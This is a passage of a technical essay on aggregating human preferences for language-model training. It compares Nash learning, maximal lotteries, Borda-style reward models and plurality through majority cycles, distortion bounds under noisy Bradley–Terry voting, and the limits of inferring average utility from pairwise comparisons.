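4. Compute P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ ln(π(y)/μ(y)). If this is positive, adjust the policy to make y more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.
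5. Repeat with the updated policy and opponent.

The blend addresses a problem with pure self-play. If the policy mostly answers A, then C does well against it, so training moves towards C, then B, then back to A. The average of all past policies may converge while the latest one keeps cycling, but storing many copies of a large model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges in a simplified version of the blended method that stores a separate probability for each answer. After T steps, its KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the equilibrium closer to the maximal lottery but makes this bound 100 times larger.

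Munos and colleagues also tried the method on summarising text, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The judge preferred the summaries of a policy trained with β = 0.125 to those of an RLHF policy about 60% of the time, compared with 49% for pure self-play and 15% for training against the fixed reference policy. They caution that this isn't a fair comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, because the two rely on different learned models. The experiment also doesn't test what happens in a cycle.

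*Jackpot!* tests that on a very small scale, by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour using 2,048 simulated comparisons. When the simulated preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, a self-play method related to Nash learning produced red, green and blue about a third of the time each. RLHF produced green every time, although nothing in the population's preferences favoured green. With a different population, in which blue was the Condorcet winner and red the Borda winner, self-play produced blue and RLHF produced red. These results match the theory, but choosing among three words is much easier than choosing among all possible answers to a prompt.

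### How common are cycles?

In theory, cycles can be very common. Liu and colleagues simulated populations by randomly drawing the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6% of these populations had a cycle. If at least three annotators each rank the answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

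A cycle may not matter, though, because an answer outside it may beat every answer in it. Whether there is a Condorcet winner matters more. The probability of one also approaches zero as the list grows, but more slowly. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for *n* answers, so a list 100 times as long is about a tenth as likely to have a Condorcet winner.

Liu and colleagues prove that the same rates hold, apart from logarithmic factors, if some answers are better than others. They generate rankings with the Plackett–Luce formula, keep the answers' weights within fixed bounds, and hold the number of annotators fixed while the number of answers grows. In this model, everyone's ranking is a noisy version of the same underlying order, so with enough annotators the majorities would follow that order and the cycles would disappear, unless some answers were exactly tied.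 The theorem therefore shows that small panels produce cycles by chance, but it doesn't show that large populations have cyclic preferences.

Real elections have far fewer cycles than random rankings would produce. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, but in only about 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of a varied collection that included sports results and rankings of cities. In another 8%, some option was unbeaten but tied with a rival. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to another, which requires a cycle. This happened in 35% of the city rankings.

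The closest evidence from AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds around any loop of models must add up to zero. Violations of this rule accounted for 4.2% of the total squared log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). After correcting for noise, the misfit was only about 0.0013 bits per comparison.

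This is evidence against a single score, but not necessarily for majority cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, A may still beat C by less than Bradley–Terry predicts, which violates Bradley–Terry without creating a cycle. The votes also compare whole models rather than answers to one prompt, and combining votes from many prompts and annotators can itself create inconsistencies.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) argues that most cycles in such data are noise, because removing them improved results on several tasks. Those results support removing cycles for those tasks, but imposing an order could improve benchmark scores even if some cycles reflected real conflicts.

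If cycles among the best answers are rare, Nash learning and standard RLHF may differ in practice mainly when there is no cycle but the Condorcet and Borda winners are different answers, as in the running example.

### Objections to randomising

With a lottery, two people who ask the same question can get different answers by chance. This is hard to defend if the question is, for example, who qualifies for a benefit. The agent could draw once and give everyone that answer from then on. But in a cycle, a majority would then keep getting an answer they like less than one particular alternative.

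But a fixed choice can be just as arbitrary. In the colour experiment, RLHF also chose green by chance, but the draw happened during training and applied to everyone. Munos and colleagues add that a small change in the population can completely change which answer RLHF favours. For example, suppose 34 people rank A, B, C, 33 rank B, C, A, and 33 rank C, A, B. Borda chooses A. If one person switches from the first ranking to the second, Borda chooses B, while each probability in the maximal lottery changes by at most two percentage points.

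As Halpern and colleagues say, the lottery reflects the unresolved disagreement in a cycle, but it doesn't reflect every disagreement. If 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B, for example, it always chooses A. Nash learning, which Liu and colleagues describe as preserving minority preferences, does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. Even then, the probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups.

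Gaining support can even reduce an option's chances. In the original cycle, suppose five of the 35 people who rank B, C, A move A up to second place. C's margin over A falls from 20 to 10, and A's probability rises from 50% to 56%. If the same five people then move A up to first place, its margin over B grows from 30 to 40, and its probability falls back to 50%. This happens because the lottery gives more probability to C, which beats A, as A's margin over B grows.

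Duplicates affect maximal lotteries less than they affect Borda. Adding B′, the paraphrase of B that changed the Borda winner from B to A, leaves A at 50% and C at 30%, while B and B′ share the other 20%. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that maximal lotteries have both this protection against duplicates and a second property: if two separate groups would get the same lottery, the combined group gets it too. No rule that names winners without giving them probabilities has both properties.

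The protection also covers copies that people don't consider equally good, as long as everyone ranks them next to each other. This is useful because people often prefer one near-copy to another. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that, among 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, apparently because people focus on the few details that differ.

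But the protection can fail if some people rank another option between the near-copies. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49, and someone adds a slightly better version of B that wins over two of A's supporters. The new version beats A by 51 to 49, so A's probability drops from 100% to zero. Halpern and colleagues note that such shifts can occur no matter how similar the two versions are. The penalty in Nash learning reduces these shifts. At τ = 0.1, with a reference policy that chooses two options equally often, a 51–49 majority raises the policy's probability of choosing the preferred option only to about 52.5%.

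The lottery also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. In the first population of the running example, it chooses A, although B has a much higher average utility. An agent that knew everyone's utilities could maximise average utility without randomising, because a lottery's average can't exceed that of the best option in it. An agent that has only the ballots doesn't know which option is best, and randomising can limit how much average utility it loses in the worst case, as the next section explains.

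## How much welfare can be lost when votes hide intensity?

In the running example, 55 people rank three options in the order A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. If the first of the two populations cast those ballots, A has an average utility of 0.55 and B has 0.945, so choosing A loses a factor of 0.945/0.55 ≈ 1.72. If the second population cast them, A still has 0.55 but B has only 0.145, so choosing B loses a factor of 0.55/0.145 ≈ 3.79. An agent that sees only the ballots can't tell which population cast them, so it has to risk one of these losses.

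*Distortion* measures this risk as the worst-case ratio, over every population a method might face, between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 always chooses the best option, while one with a distortion of 4 may deliver only a quarter of the available utility. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006, and the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) describes its later use for committees, participatory budgeting and matching.

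### Rankings without errors

The loss can be larger than in the two populations above. If the 55 people value all three options at almost nothing and the 45 value B at 1, choosing A loses nearly all the possible welfare, and the ratio has no upper limit. Researchers therefore usually fix each person's scale. *Unit-sum* utilities are never negative and add up to 1 for each person. *Unit-range* utilities run from 0 for a person's worst option to 1 for their best. Both are assumptions about how to compare people, and the ballots provide no evidence for either.

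With unit-sum utilities, choosing A does worst if the 55 are practically indifferent, with about 1/3 for each option, and the 45 care only about B. A's total is then 18.3 and B's is 63.3, a ratio of 3.45. Choosing B does worst if the 55 care only about A and the 45 are indifferent, which gives a ratio of 70/15 ≈ 4.67. But if the agent chooses A with probability 0.525 and B otherwise, it never loses more than a factor of about 1.60, because it has a good chance of choosing the better option in either case. (This isn't the maximal lottery, which always chooses A here.)

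Losses can be much larger with more options. Suppose 100 voters, in ten groups of ten, rank 11 options. Each group has its own favourite, and everybody ranks the eleventh option, a compromise, second. The compromise beats each of the favourites by 90 to 10, so Copeland's rule chooses it, and so does the Borda count. But if people care only about their favourites, the compromise is worth nothing to anyone, and the ratio is infinite.

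Plurality chooses one of the favourites. In the worst case, the ten people who rank it first value all 11 options equally, at 1/11 each, and the other 90 value their own favourite and the compromise at 1/2 each. The winner's total is then 0.9 and the compromise's is 45.9, about 50 times as much. In general, plurality can't lose more than a factor of *m*² with *m* options, because the winner gets at least 1/*m* of the first places, each voter values their first choice at 1/*m* or more, and no option can average more than 1.

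*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) summarises the classical results. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that Borda and every rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. Caragiannis and Procaccia showed in 2011 that no rule can achieve a lower order of distortion than plurality's m² without randomising. Boutilier and colleagues showed in 2012 that even randomised rules lose a factor of order √m.

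An example with 100 options shows where √m comes from. Suppose there are ten groups of ten voters, and each group ranks a different option first. Members of one group value their first choice at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90 people value all 100 options at 1/100. The intense group's first choice has a total value of 10.9, and every other option has 0.9. The ballots can be the same whichever group is intense, and any rule must give some group's first choice a probability of 10% or less. If that group is the intense one, the expected total is at most 1.9, so the best option's total is at least 5.7 times as high.

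| Rule | Assumption about utilities | Distortion with *m* options |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, Copeland | Unit-sum | Unbounded |
| Plurality | Unit-sum | Order m² |
| Best randomised rule | Unit-sum or unit-range | Order √m |

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) describes the Stable Lottery Rule, which achieves a factor of √m. The rule is related to maximal lotteries and works with small groups of options. How utilities are normalised can matter a lot. The Harmonic Rule, an older randomised method, comes within a logarithmic factor of √m with unit-sum utilities, but loses a factor of more than m^(2/3) with unit-range utilities.

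These results offer little reassurance to someone training a language model, because the model can give so many different answers that √m is enormous. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features. The distortion then need not grow with the number of options, and adding duplicate options does no harm.

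Another approach, *metric distortion*, represents voters and options as points in a space, where a greater distance means that an option suits a voter less. Suppose two voters disagree about options X and Y, and the rule chooses X. The voter who prefers X may be halfway between the two options, while the other is right at Y. The distances then add up to 1 + 2 = 3 for X and 1 + 0 = 1 for Y, a ratio of 3. No deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio, and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, credits Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah with a rule that achieves 3. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, prove that a randomised rule can achieve 2.1248, just above the known lower limit of 2.1126. These ratios are small, but they depend on the assumption that preferences behave like distances.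 Gölz and colleagues object that if one person likes both X and Y, and another likes X, the triangle inequality forces the second person to like Y as well.

### Why errors help

The classical results assume that people never make mistakes, so someone who strongly prefers A casts the same ballot as someone who barely prefers it. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same inverse temperature β, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. The share of people who choose A over B then differs between the two populations:

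| | First population (B is better on average) | Second population (A is better on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 55% | 55% |
| β = 50 | 54.6% | 55% |
| β = 5 | 34.5% | 66.5% |
| β = 1 | 41% | 59.4% |

At β = 5, the majority vote picks the better option in both populations. In the first, the 55 people who slightly prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, so their votes partly cancel out, while the 45 who strongly prefer B choose it more than 99% of the time. At β = 50, even people with a slight preference almost always vote for the option they prefer, so A wins again. The winner switches from B to A at β ≈ 23.

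If the chance of choosing an option rose linearly with the utility gap, the margin of victory would be proportional to the difference in average utility. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

The shared β also makes people's utilities comparable, as unit-sum or unit-range scales do in the classical theory. It uses errors as the common unit, so two people who are equally consistent about a choice are assumed to have equal amounts at stake. If some people are more careful than others, this comparison is wrong, and so are the guarantees that follow from it.

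### The bound for maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a random choice that no other option or lottery beats on average. Gölz and colleagues bound its welfare loss by placing the logistic curve between straight lines. Here σ is the logistic function, P(x over y) is the share of people who choose x over y, and U(x) is the average utility of x.

1. Suppose someone values x at *u* and y at *v*. They choose x with probability σ(β(u − v)). When the gap u − v is positive, the curve bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope T = β/4. It lies above the straight line that joins its values at gaps of 0 and 1, which has slope K = σ(β) − ½. When the gap is negative, the two lines change places.

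2. In both cases, σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ Tu − Kv. For a positive gap, the left side is at most T(u − v), and for a negative gap it is at most K(u − v). Neither exceeds Tu − Kv, because K ≤ T and utilities are never negative.

3. Averaging over everyone gives P(x over y) − ½ ≤ T·U(x) − K·U(y). Individual utilities have dropped out, which is the reason for using straight lines.

4. A maximal lottery π wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, including the option x* with the highest average utility. Applying step 3 to π and x* gives 0 ≤ T·U(π) − K·U(x*).

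5. Therefore U(x*)/U(π) ≤ T/K = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

| β | Chance of choosing a worthless option over a perfect one | Greatest loss for a maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of options. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose a worthless option over a perfect one about 1% of the time, which gives β ≈ 4.6 and a loss of at most 2.34.

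The guarantee gets better as people make more mistakes, but only with unlimited data. At β = 0.1, a utility gap of 0.1 that everyone shares raises the better option's share from 50% to 50.25%. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 160,000 comparisons of that pair.

### Why no method can do better with one comparison each

Gölz and colleagues also construct a population for which every method fails, with β = 5. About 20% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When people compare the special option with any other, the 20% almost always choose it, and the 80% choose it 38% of the time because they barely care. Overall, the special option gets exactly half the votes in each comparison, and every other pair splits evenly too.

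So every comparison splits evenly, and an agent can't tell which option is special, however many people it asks. The special option's average utility is 0.199, about 2.48 times the 0.080 of every other option. As the majority's utility shrinks from 0.1 towards 0, with the camp sizes adjusted to keep every vote tied, the ratio rises to 2.53, exactly the bound for maximal lotteries.

A large welfare loss requires many options. With two options, an agent that guesses is right half the time and loses welfare by a factor of only 1.43, which rises to 2.45 with 100 options.

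It also requires that each person answers only one question. With two or more answers from each person, an agent could notice that some people keep choosing the special option and others often reject it. For multiple answers per person, Gölz and colleagues prove the same limit only for methods that give an option at most a 1/m chance of being chosen if it loses every majority contest. Borda and maximal lotteries meet this condition, so extra answers don't improve their worst case. A method that looks for patterns within each person's answers might do better.

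### Borda, Copeland and plurality

Gölz and colleagues proved that Borda's distortion is at most (T/K)², the square of the bound for maximal lotteries. Borda compares two options through their results against third options, so the proof has to use the straight-line bounds twice. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, replaced the square with 2T/K, or

β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

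and proved the same bound for Copeland. At β = 10, this lowers Borda's limit from 25 to 10. When β is below about 3.8, the squared bound is still the lower of the two.

These limits are close to the true worst cases. At β = 10, a construction by Gölz and colleagues makes Borda lose a factor of about 8.0. As β grows, Borda and Copeland can both lose a factor of nearly β, about twice as much as a maximal lottery. Copeland does badly because it ignores the margins of victory, which now contain information about intensity. Randomising also seems to help. Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule based on pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision can lose a factor of nearly 5β/8 when β is large, compared with β/2 for maximal lotteries.

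Plurality does far worse. Suppose 199 of 200 answers are near-copies of one another, and 99% of people value each copy at 1 and the remaining answer at 0. The other 1% have the opposite preferences. At β = 10, the majority's first choices are spread across the copies, so each copy gets about 0.5% of the vote. The remaining answer gets nearly 1% and wins, even though its average utility is 0.01 and each copy's is 0.99. Alipour and Goyal prove that plurality's distortion grows at least as fast as the smaller of e^β and *m*, up to a constant factor.

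This reverses the classical ranking, in which plurality was the best deterministic rule and Borda and Copeland were the worst. Gölz and colleagues called the recommendation of plurality unnatural, because social choice theorists widely disregard that rule. The recommendation held because the classical theory allowed a voter's second choice to be worth nothing to that voter. Under the noisy model, an option that nearly everyone values at nothing can't keep winning comparisons against options people value highly.

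Alipour and Goyal also find that choosing a random voter's favourite has a distortion of order *m*, partly because of a questionable feature of the Plackett–Luce model they use for rankings. If one answer is perfect and a million are worthless, a voter with β = 5 puts the perfect answer first only about 0.015% of the time, because each worthless answer has a small chance of being ranked first by mistake. Real people with a list that long would probably make different mistakes. The plurality example doesn't depend on this feature, since splitting votes between near-copies is a problem even when nobody makes mistakes.

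### RLHF near a reference policy

A standard reward model with unlimited data ranks answers by Borda score, so the Borda bounds would apply if RLHF could move the policy without limit. In practice, developers keep the policy close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues show that this restriction can make the welfare loss grow exponentially with β.

In the proof's example, X and Y are single answers, and Z is a large set of similar answers that each person values equally. At β = 10, Z contains about 88,000 answers. Nearly everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while 0.045% of people value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. X's average utility is about 0.1, and Y's is about 0.00045.

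When people compare X and Y directly, 73% choose X. But nearly all the training comparisons involve Z, which X beats about 3.5 times in 10,000 and Y beats about 5 times in 10,000. Y does better against Z because the minority almost always chooses Y over Z but chooses X over Z only half the time. This difference outweighs the majority's slight preference for X, so the reward model scores Y above X.

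If the policy could move freely, this wouldn't matter, because it would choose Z, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But the reference policy hardly ever produces Z and splits its answers evenly between X and Y. The limit on movement lets the policy shift entirely to X or entirely to Y, but not give Z any appreciable probability. RLHF shifts to Y, when shifting to X would have given about 220 times the average utility. In the same construction, the factor is 3 at β = 5 and more than 2 million at β = 20. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

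Nash learning, which approximates a maximal lottery by training, chooses between X and Y by comparing them directly, so it shifts to X. Under the restriction, its general bound of T/K still holds relative to the best permitted policy, because step 4 of the proof requires only that the policy does at least as well as each permitted opponent.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy gives, and isn't a basic property of RLHF. Suppose the comparisons in the example above used answers from the reference policy. Nearly all of them would then be between X and Y, X would win 73% of these, and RLHF would correctly shift to X. Oko and colleagues prove that when the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to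 β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant.

That constant can still matter. Even without a mismatch, the construction makes Borda lose a factor of 8.0 at β = 10, compared with 5.0 for a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues had noted that this lower limit applies to the matched case, but otherwise left that case open.

The reply analyses RLHF with *reward clipping*, which limits scores to a fixed range. In the example, the fitted scores for X and Y are about 8.0 and 7.6 below Z's. If we clip every score to at most 5 below Z's, X and Y tie, and the policy stays close to an even split between them. It then loses a factor of about 2 instead of 220. Clipping prevents a small difference between two very low scores from pushing the policy to the worse answer, though it doesn't identify the better one.

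When the distributions don't match, some loss remains. Oko and colleagues find that, over a representative range of penalties on movement, distortion grows in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the log ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. If we ignore constants, losing a factor of 220 at β = 10 would require a B of about 22, so some answer would have to be billions of times more common in one distribution than in the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

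For long answers, though, a large B may not be unusual. If two models differ by 10% in the probability of each word, always in the same direction, their log ratio over a 300-word answer is 300 × ln 1.1 ≈ 29. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers could easily have a mismatch of that size. The actual loss may be far smaller, because the bound describes the worst population for a given mismatch. Still, the reply is most reassuring for developers who collect fresh comparisons of their own model's answers.

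Correlated draws can be worse than independent draws from a badly chosen distribution. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF without clipping can have unbounded distortion at any β if certain pairs come up more often than independent draws would produce. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows people more comparisons of new and highly ranked models.

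### Worst cases and ordinary ones

All these bounds describe the worst-case population, and most populations lose less welfare. At β = 5, a maximal lottery chooses the option with the higher average utility in both populations of the running example, so it loses no welfare, although its worst case is 2.53.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a bound that depends on how much people agree. R is the average utility people would get if everyone received their own favourite, minus the average utility of the best single option or lottery. A maximal lottery's average utility is at most (T/K − 1) × R below that best. In the first population, R is 1 − 0.945 = 0.055, so at β = 5 the lottery loses at most a factor of 1.10. In the second, R is 0.64 − 0.55 = 0.09, and the lottery loses at most a factor of 1.33. If everyone has the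 same favourite, R is zero and the lottery loses nothing. An agent can't calculate R from the votes, because R depends on the hidden utilities, but evidence that people mostly agree is a reason to expect a small loss.

Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained policies on these comparisons, and then measured average utility with ratings they had held back. With Nash learning, which chose everyone's coffee by the same lottery, the group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.28. This is one small dataset, and because the comparisons were simulated, it can't show whether people's real errors follow the model. A later section covers their own method, which adapts to groups.

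Another alternative to the worst case is to study random voters, as *Beyond the worst case* (2023) does with "impartial culture" electorates. But majority cycles are rare in real elections, which suggests that random voters aren't typical either.

A large ratio can also come with a small loss. In the population where every method fails, the ratio is highest when the majority's utility for every option is close to zero. If that utility is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the special option averages 0.0025 and the others 0.0010. The ratio is 2.53, but the difference is only 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1. At β = 5, the largest loss in this family of examples is about 0.21. It occurs when the majority's utility is about 0.35, where the ratio is only about 2.

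Unlike comparisons of average utility, the ratio also requires a meaningful zero. If we add 1 to everyone's utilities in the first population, B still leads A by 0.395, but the ratio falls from 1.72 to 1.945/1.55 ≈ 1.25. So it makes sense to say that a method loses half of the available utility only if zero stands for something definite, such as getting no useful answer.

Distortion measures only average utility, so someone who favours majority rule would accept the factor of 1.72 in the first population, and an egalitarian would accept the factor of 3.79 in the second.

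## Can average utility be inferred from one ordinal answer per person?

Average utility cannot be inferred from one ordinal answer per person without further assumptions. Suppose people compare a new answer, X, with the current one, Y, and choose according to a logistic model with β = 1. In one population, nobody cares which answer they get. In another, 66.2% of people gain 1 unit of utility from switching to X and 33.8% lose 3 units.

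| | Gain from X | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the first population | 0 | 50% |
| 66.2% of the second population | 1 | 73.1% |
| 33.8% of the second population | −3 | 4.7% |

X gets half the votes in both populations, but the average gain is 0 in the first and about −0.35 in the second. If we swap X and Y in the second population, the vote is still tied and the average gain is +0.35. So we can't tell from a tied vote which answer is better on average. This happens because the logistic curve flattens. Someone who loses 3 has three times as much at stake as someone who gains 1, but moves the vote less than twice as far from 50%.

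A clear majority for X doesn't prove that X raises average utility either. If 70% of people gain 3 from X and 30% lose 20, X gets two-thirds of the votes but lowers average utility by 3.9.

### A general impossibility

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no method can reliably rank options by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for two options and error-free voters, and Procaccia and colleagues one for Bradley–Terry. The new proof covers any continuous curve that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. One version of it goes like this:

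1. Take any population whose average utilities rank the options without ties. Multiply everyone's utilities by a number γ, then add indifferent people until the original group makes up only 1/γ of the total. The average utilities stay the same.

2. The votes move towards a tie. If everyone gains 1 from X, then X gets 73% of the votes. At γ = 100, one person in a hundred gains 100 and the rest are indifferent, so X gets 50.5%. At γ = 1,000, it gets 50.05%.

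3. As γ grows, the answers look more and more like coin flips, whichever ranking we started with. Suppose a method could beat chance for every population, using an amount of data that depends only on the average utilities. When given coin flips, it would have to produce every possible ranking more often than chance. That is impossible, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

At any fixed γ, the votes slightly favor the option with higher average utility, so this argument shows only that no set amount of data is always enough. The tied population at the start of this section shows that even unlimited data may not be enough.

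If the agent knows β and everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, a large majority can sometimes show that X is better on average. The tied example is still possible at β = 5, with gains of 0.2 and losses of 0.6. Also at β = 5, if 74% of people gain 0.35 and 26% lose 1, the average gain is about zero and X gets about 63% of the votes. X cannot get a larger share at that β if it is worse on average, so a larger majority would show that it is better. At β = 1, any majority above about 50.5% would show this. If people vote without errors, even a 99% majority can favor the option with lower average utility, because 99 people might gain 0.01 each while one person loses 1.

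Maximin and Nash welfare are even harder to infer than average utility, because they depend on the zero points of people's utilities, which can't be determined from comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem.

### Expected utility for each rank

Before it sees any votes, an agent could start with a prior, which is a belief about how utilities are distributed. Suppose it assumes that each voter's utility for each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With three options, a voter's three utilities divide that interval into four pieces of equal expected length. The voter's first choice therefore has an expected utility of 3/4, the second 1/2 and the third 1/4.

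Adding these numbers over all voters gives each option's expected total utility, and the agent should choose the option with the highest total. Because the steps between ranks are equal, this scoring rule is the Borda count. In the running example, where 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A, the expected totals are 52.5 for A, 61.25 for B and 36.25 for C.

Borda made a similar argument in 1781, reasoning that a voter's middle candidate is no more likely to be close to the first than to the last (quoted in Ambuehl and Bernheim, *Interpreting the Will of the People*, 2021). Ambuehl and Bernheim trace the study of voting rules that maximise expected utility from Laplace in 1812 through Weber in 1978 and Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer in 2011 to Pivato in 2016.

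Other priors lead to other scoring rules. Suppose each utility is 1 with probability *q* and close to 0 otherwise. At *q* = 0.1, people love one option in ten and barely distinguish the rest. At *q* = 0.9, they are happy with most options and strongly dislike one in ten.

| Prior | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Value of second place, if first is worth 1 and last 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
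| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| *q* = 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.729 | 0.9 |

With this type of prior, the value in the last column always equals *q*. In the running example, A wins if *q* is below 2/11, or about 18%, and B wins if it is above. The rankings can't show which prior is right, because all of these priors make every ranking equally likely.

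If each person makes only one comparison, the shape of the prior no longer matters, because a win always raises an option's expected utility above the overall mean by as much as a loss lowers it. The agent should therefore rank options by wins minus losses. If every pair comes up equally often, this again gives the Borda ranking, which an ideal reward model also produces. So there is a utilitarian case for standard reward models, as long as the agent has no prior reason to distinguish between the options or the voters.

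This case relies heavily on independence, because the agent's confidence comes from assuming that 100 separate draws will average out. With the evenly spread prior, B's expected lead over A in the running example is 8.75, about four times its standard deviation, so the agent would be almost certain that B is better. But the second population from the first section casts exactly these ballots, and its totals are 55 for A and 14.5 for B.

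The ballots are also very unlikely under the prior. If voters' utilities were unrelated, the chance that all 100 would prefer B to C would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A more realistic prior would allow some options to be better than others for nearly everyone. Each ballot would then be evidence about other voters' utilities, and giving each rank a fixed number of points might no longer produce the best estimate.

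### Votes in proportion to utility

Votes can also be used to estimate average utility if people vote at random with suitable probabilities. Suppose each person's utilities add up to 1, and each person votes for one option, picking it with a probability equal to their utility for it. An option's expected number of votes is then the sum of everyone's utilities for it, so its share of the votes is an unbiased estimate of its average utility.

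We can try this on the two populations from the first section, after rescaling each person's utilities to add up to 1:

| Expected votes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 28.9 | 60.7 | 10.4 |
| Second population | 50 | 35 | 15 |

Ordinary ballots are identical in the two populations, but these votes favour B in the first and A in the second, as average utility does. With 100 voters, each total has a standard deviation of less than five votes. Rescaling still matters, because in the second population it makes the 45 people whose utilities never exceeded 0.2 count as much as everyone else.

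Comparisons between two options need a different rule. If people choose in proportion to utility within a pair, someone with utilities of 0.2 for X and 0.1 for Y chooses X two-thirds of the time, and someone with 0.3 and 0.6 chooses it one-third of the time. X and Y tie on average, although Y has the higher total utility. As the previous section noted, a chance that rises linearly with the difference would work:

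P(X over Y) = ½ + (u(X) − u(Y))/2,

with utilities between 0 and 1. Averaging over people then gives ½ plus half the average gain from X. If we divide the gains and losses in the opening example by 3 to fit this range, X gets 44% of the votes instead of 50%, which correctly shows that it is worse on average.

Halpern and colleagues point out that average utility can be identified from vote shares only when the relationship is linear, as it is here. This is compatible with Shirali's theorem because a probability can't exceed 1, so the relationship can't stay linear for unlimited utility gaps.

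Few people would naturally vote this way, since someone who prefers A has little reason to vote for B. Caragiannis and Procaccia studied the idea in 2011 for cooperative software agents, which a designer can program to follow such a rule. But software that knows its user's utilities could report them directly, so random votes are mainly useful for saving communication.

Turnout could have a similar effect. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in 1977 that democracy accounts for intensity because people who care less are less likely to vote. With two options, this would work exactly if each person's chance of voting were proportional to their stake, like the weighted votes in the first section. But turnout also depends on things like free time, and paid annotators usually answer whatever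 question they get.

### Symmetric differences between people

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the logistic model and make an assumption about how people differ. They assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. If some people gain 2 more from X than the average person does, equally many gain 2 less. Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility:

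1. Let *t* be the average gain from X, and let *d* be the difference between one person's gain and the average. The share of people who choose X is g(t), the average of σ(t + d) over everyone.

2. Suppose t = 0. Symmetry pairs each person who has a difference of *d* with another who has −*d*. Their chances of choosing X are σ(d) and σ(−d), which add up to 1, so X gets exactly half the votes.

3. Since σ is increasing, g(t) increases with *t*. X therefore gets more than half the votes exactly when its average gain is positive.

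For example, if half the people gain 1.65 and half lose 2.35, the average gain is −0.35 and X gets 46% of the votes.

The proof needs the *gains* to be symmetric, but Aouad and colleagues state their general assumption for each option separately, which isn't quite enough. Suppose X and Y have the same average utility. A third of people value X at 1 below that average and Y at the average, a third value X at the average and Y at 1 above it, and a third value X at 1 above it and Y at 1 below it. Each option's utilities are symmetric, but the gains from X over Y are −1, −1 and 2, and X gets only 47% of the votes. The problem doesn't arise in their version for linear utilities, which assumes that people's whole lists of feature weights are symmetric around the average list.

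The *sign estimator* chooses the scores that contradict the fewest individual answers. It uses only the signs of the score gaps, not their sizes. If every pair comes up equally often and each option can have any score, this is the Kemeny rule. So Kemeny and Borda can both be justified as maximising average utility, but under different assumptions about people. In the running example, the symmetry assumption supports A and the independent prior supports B.

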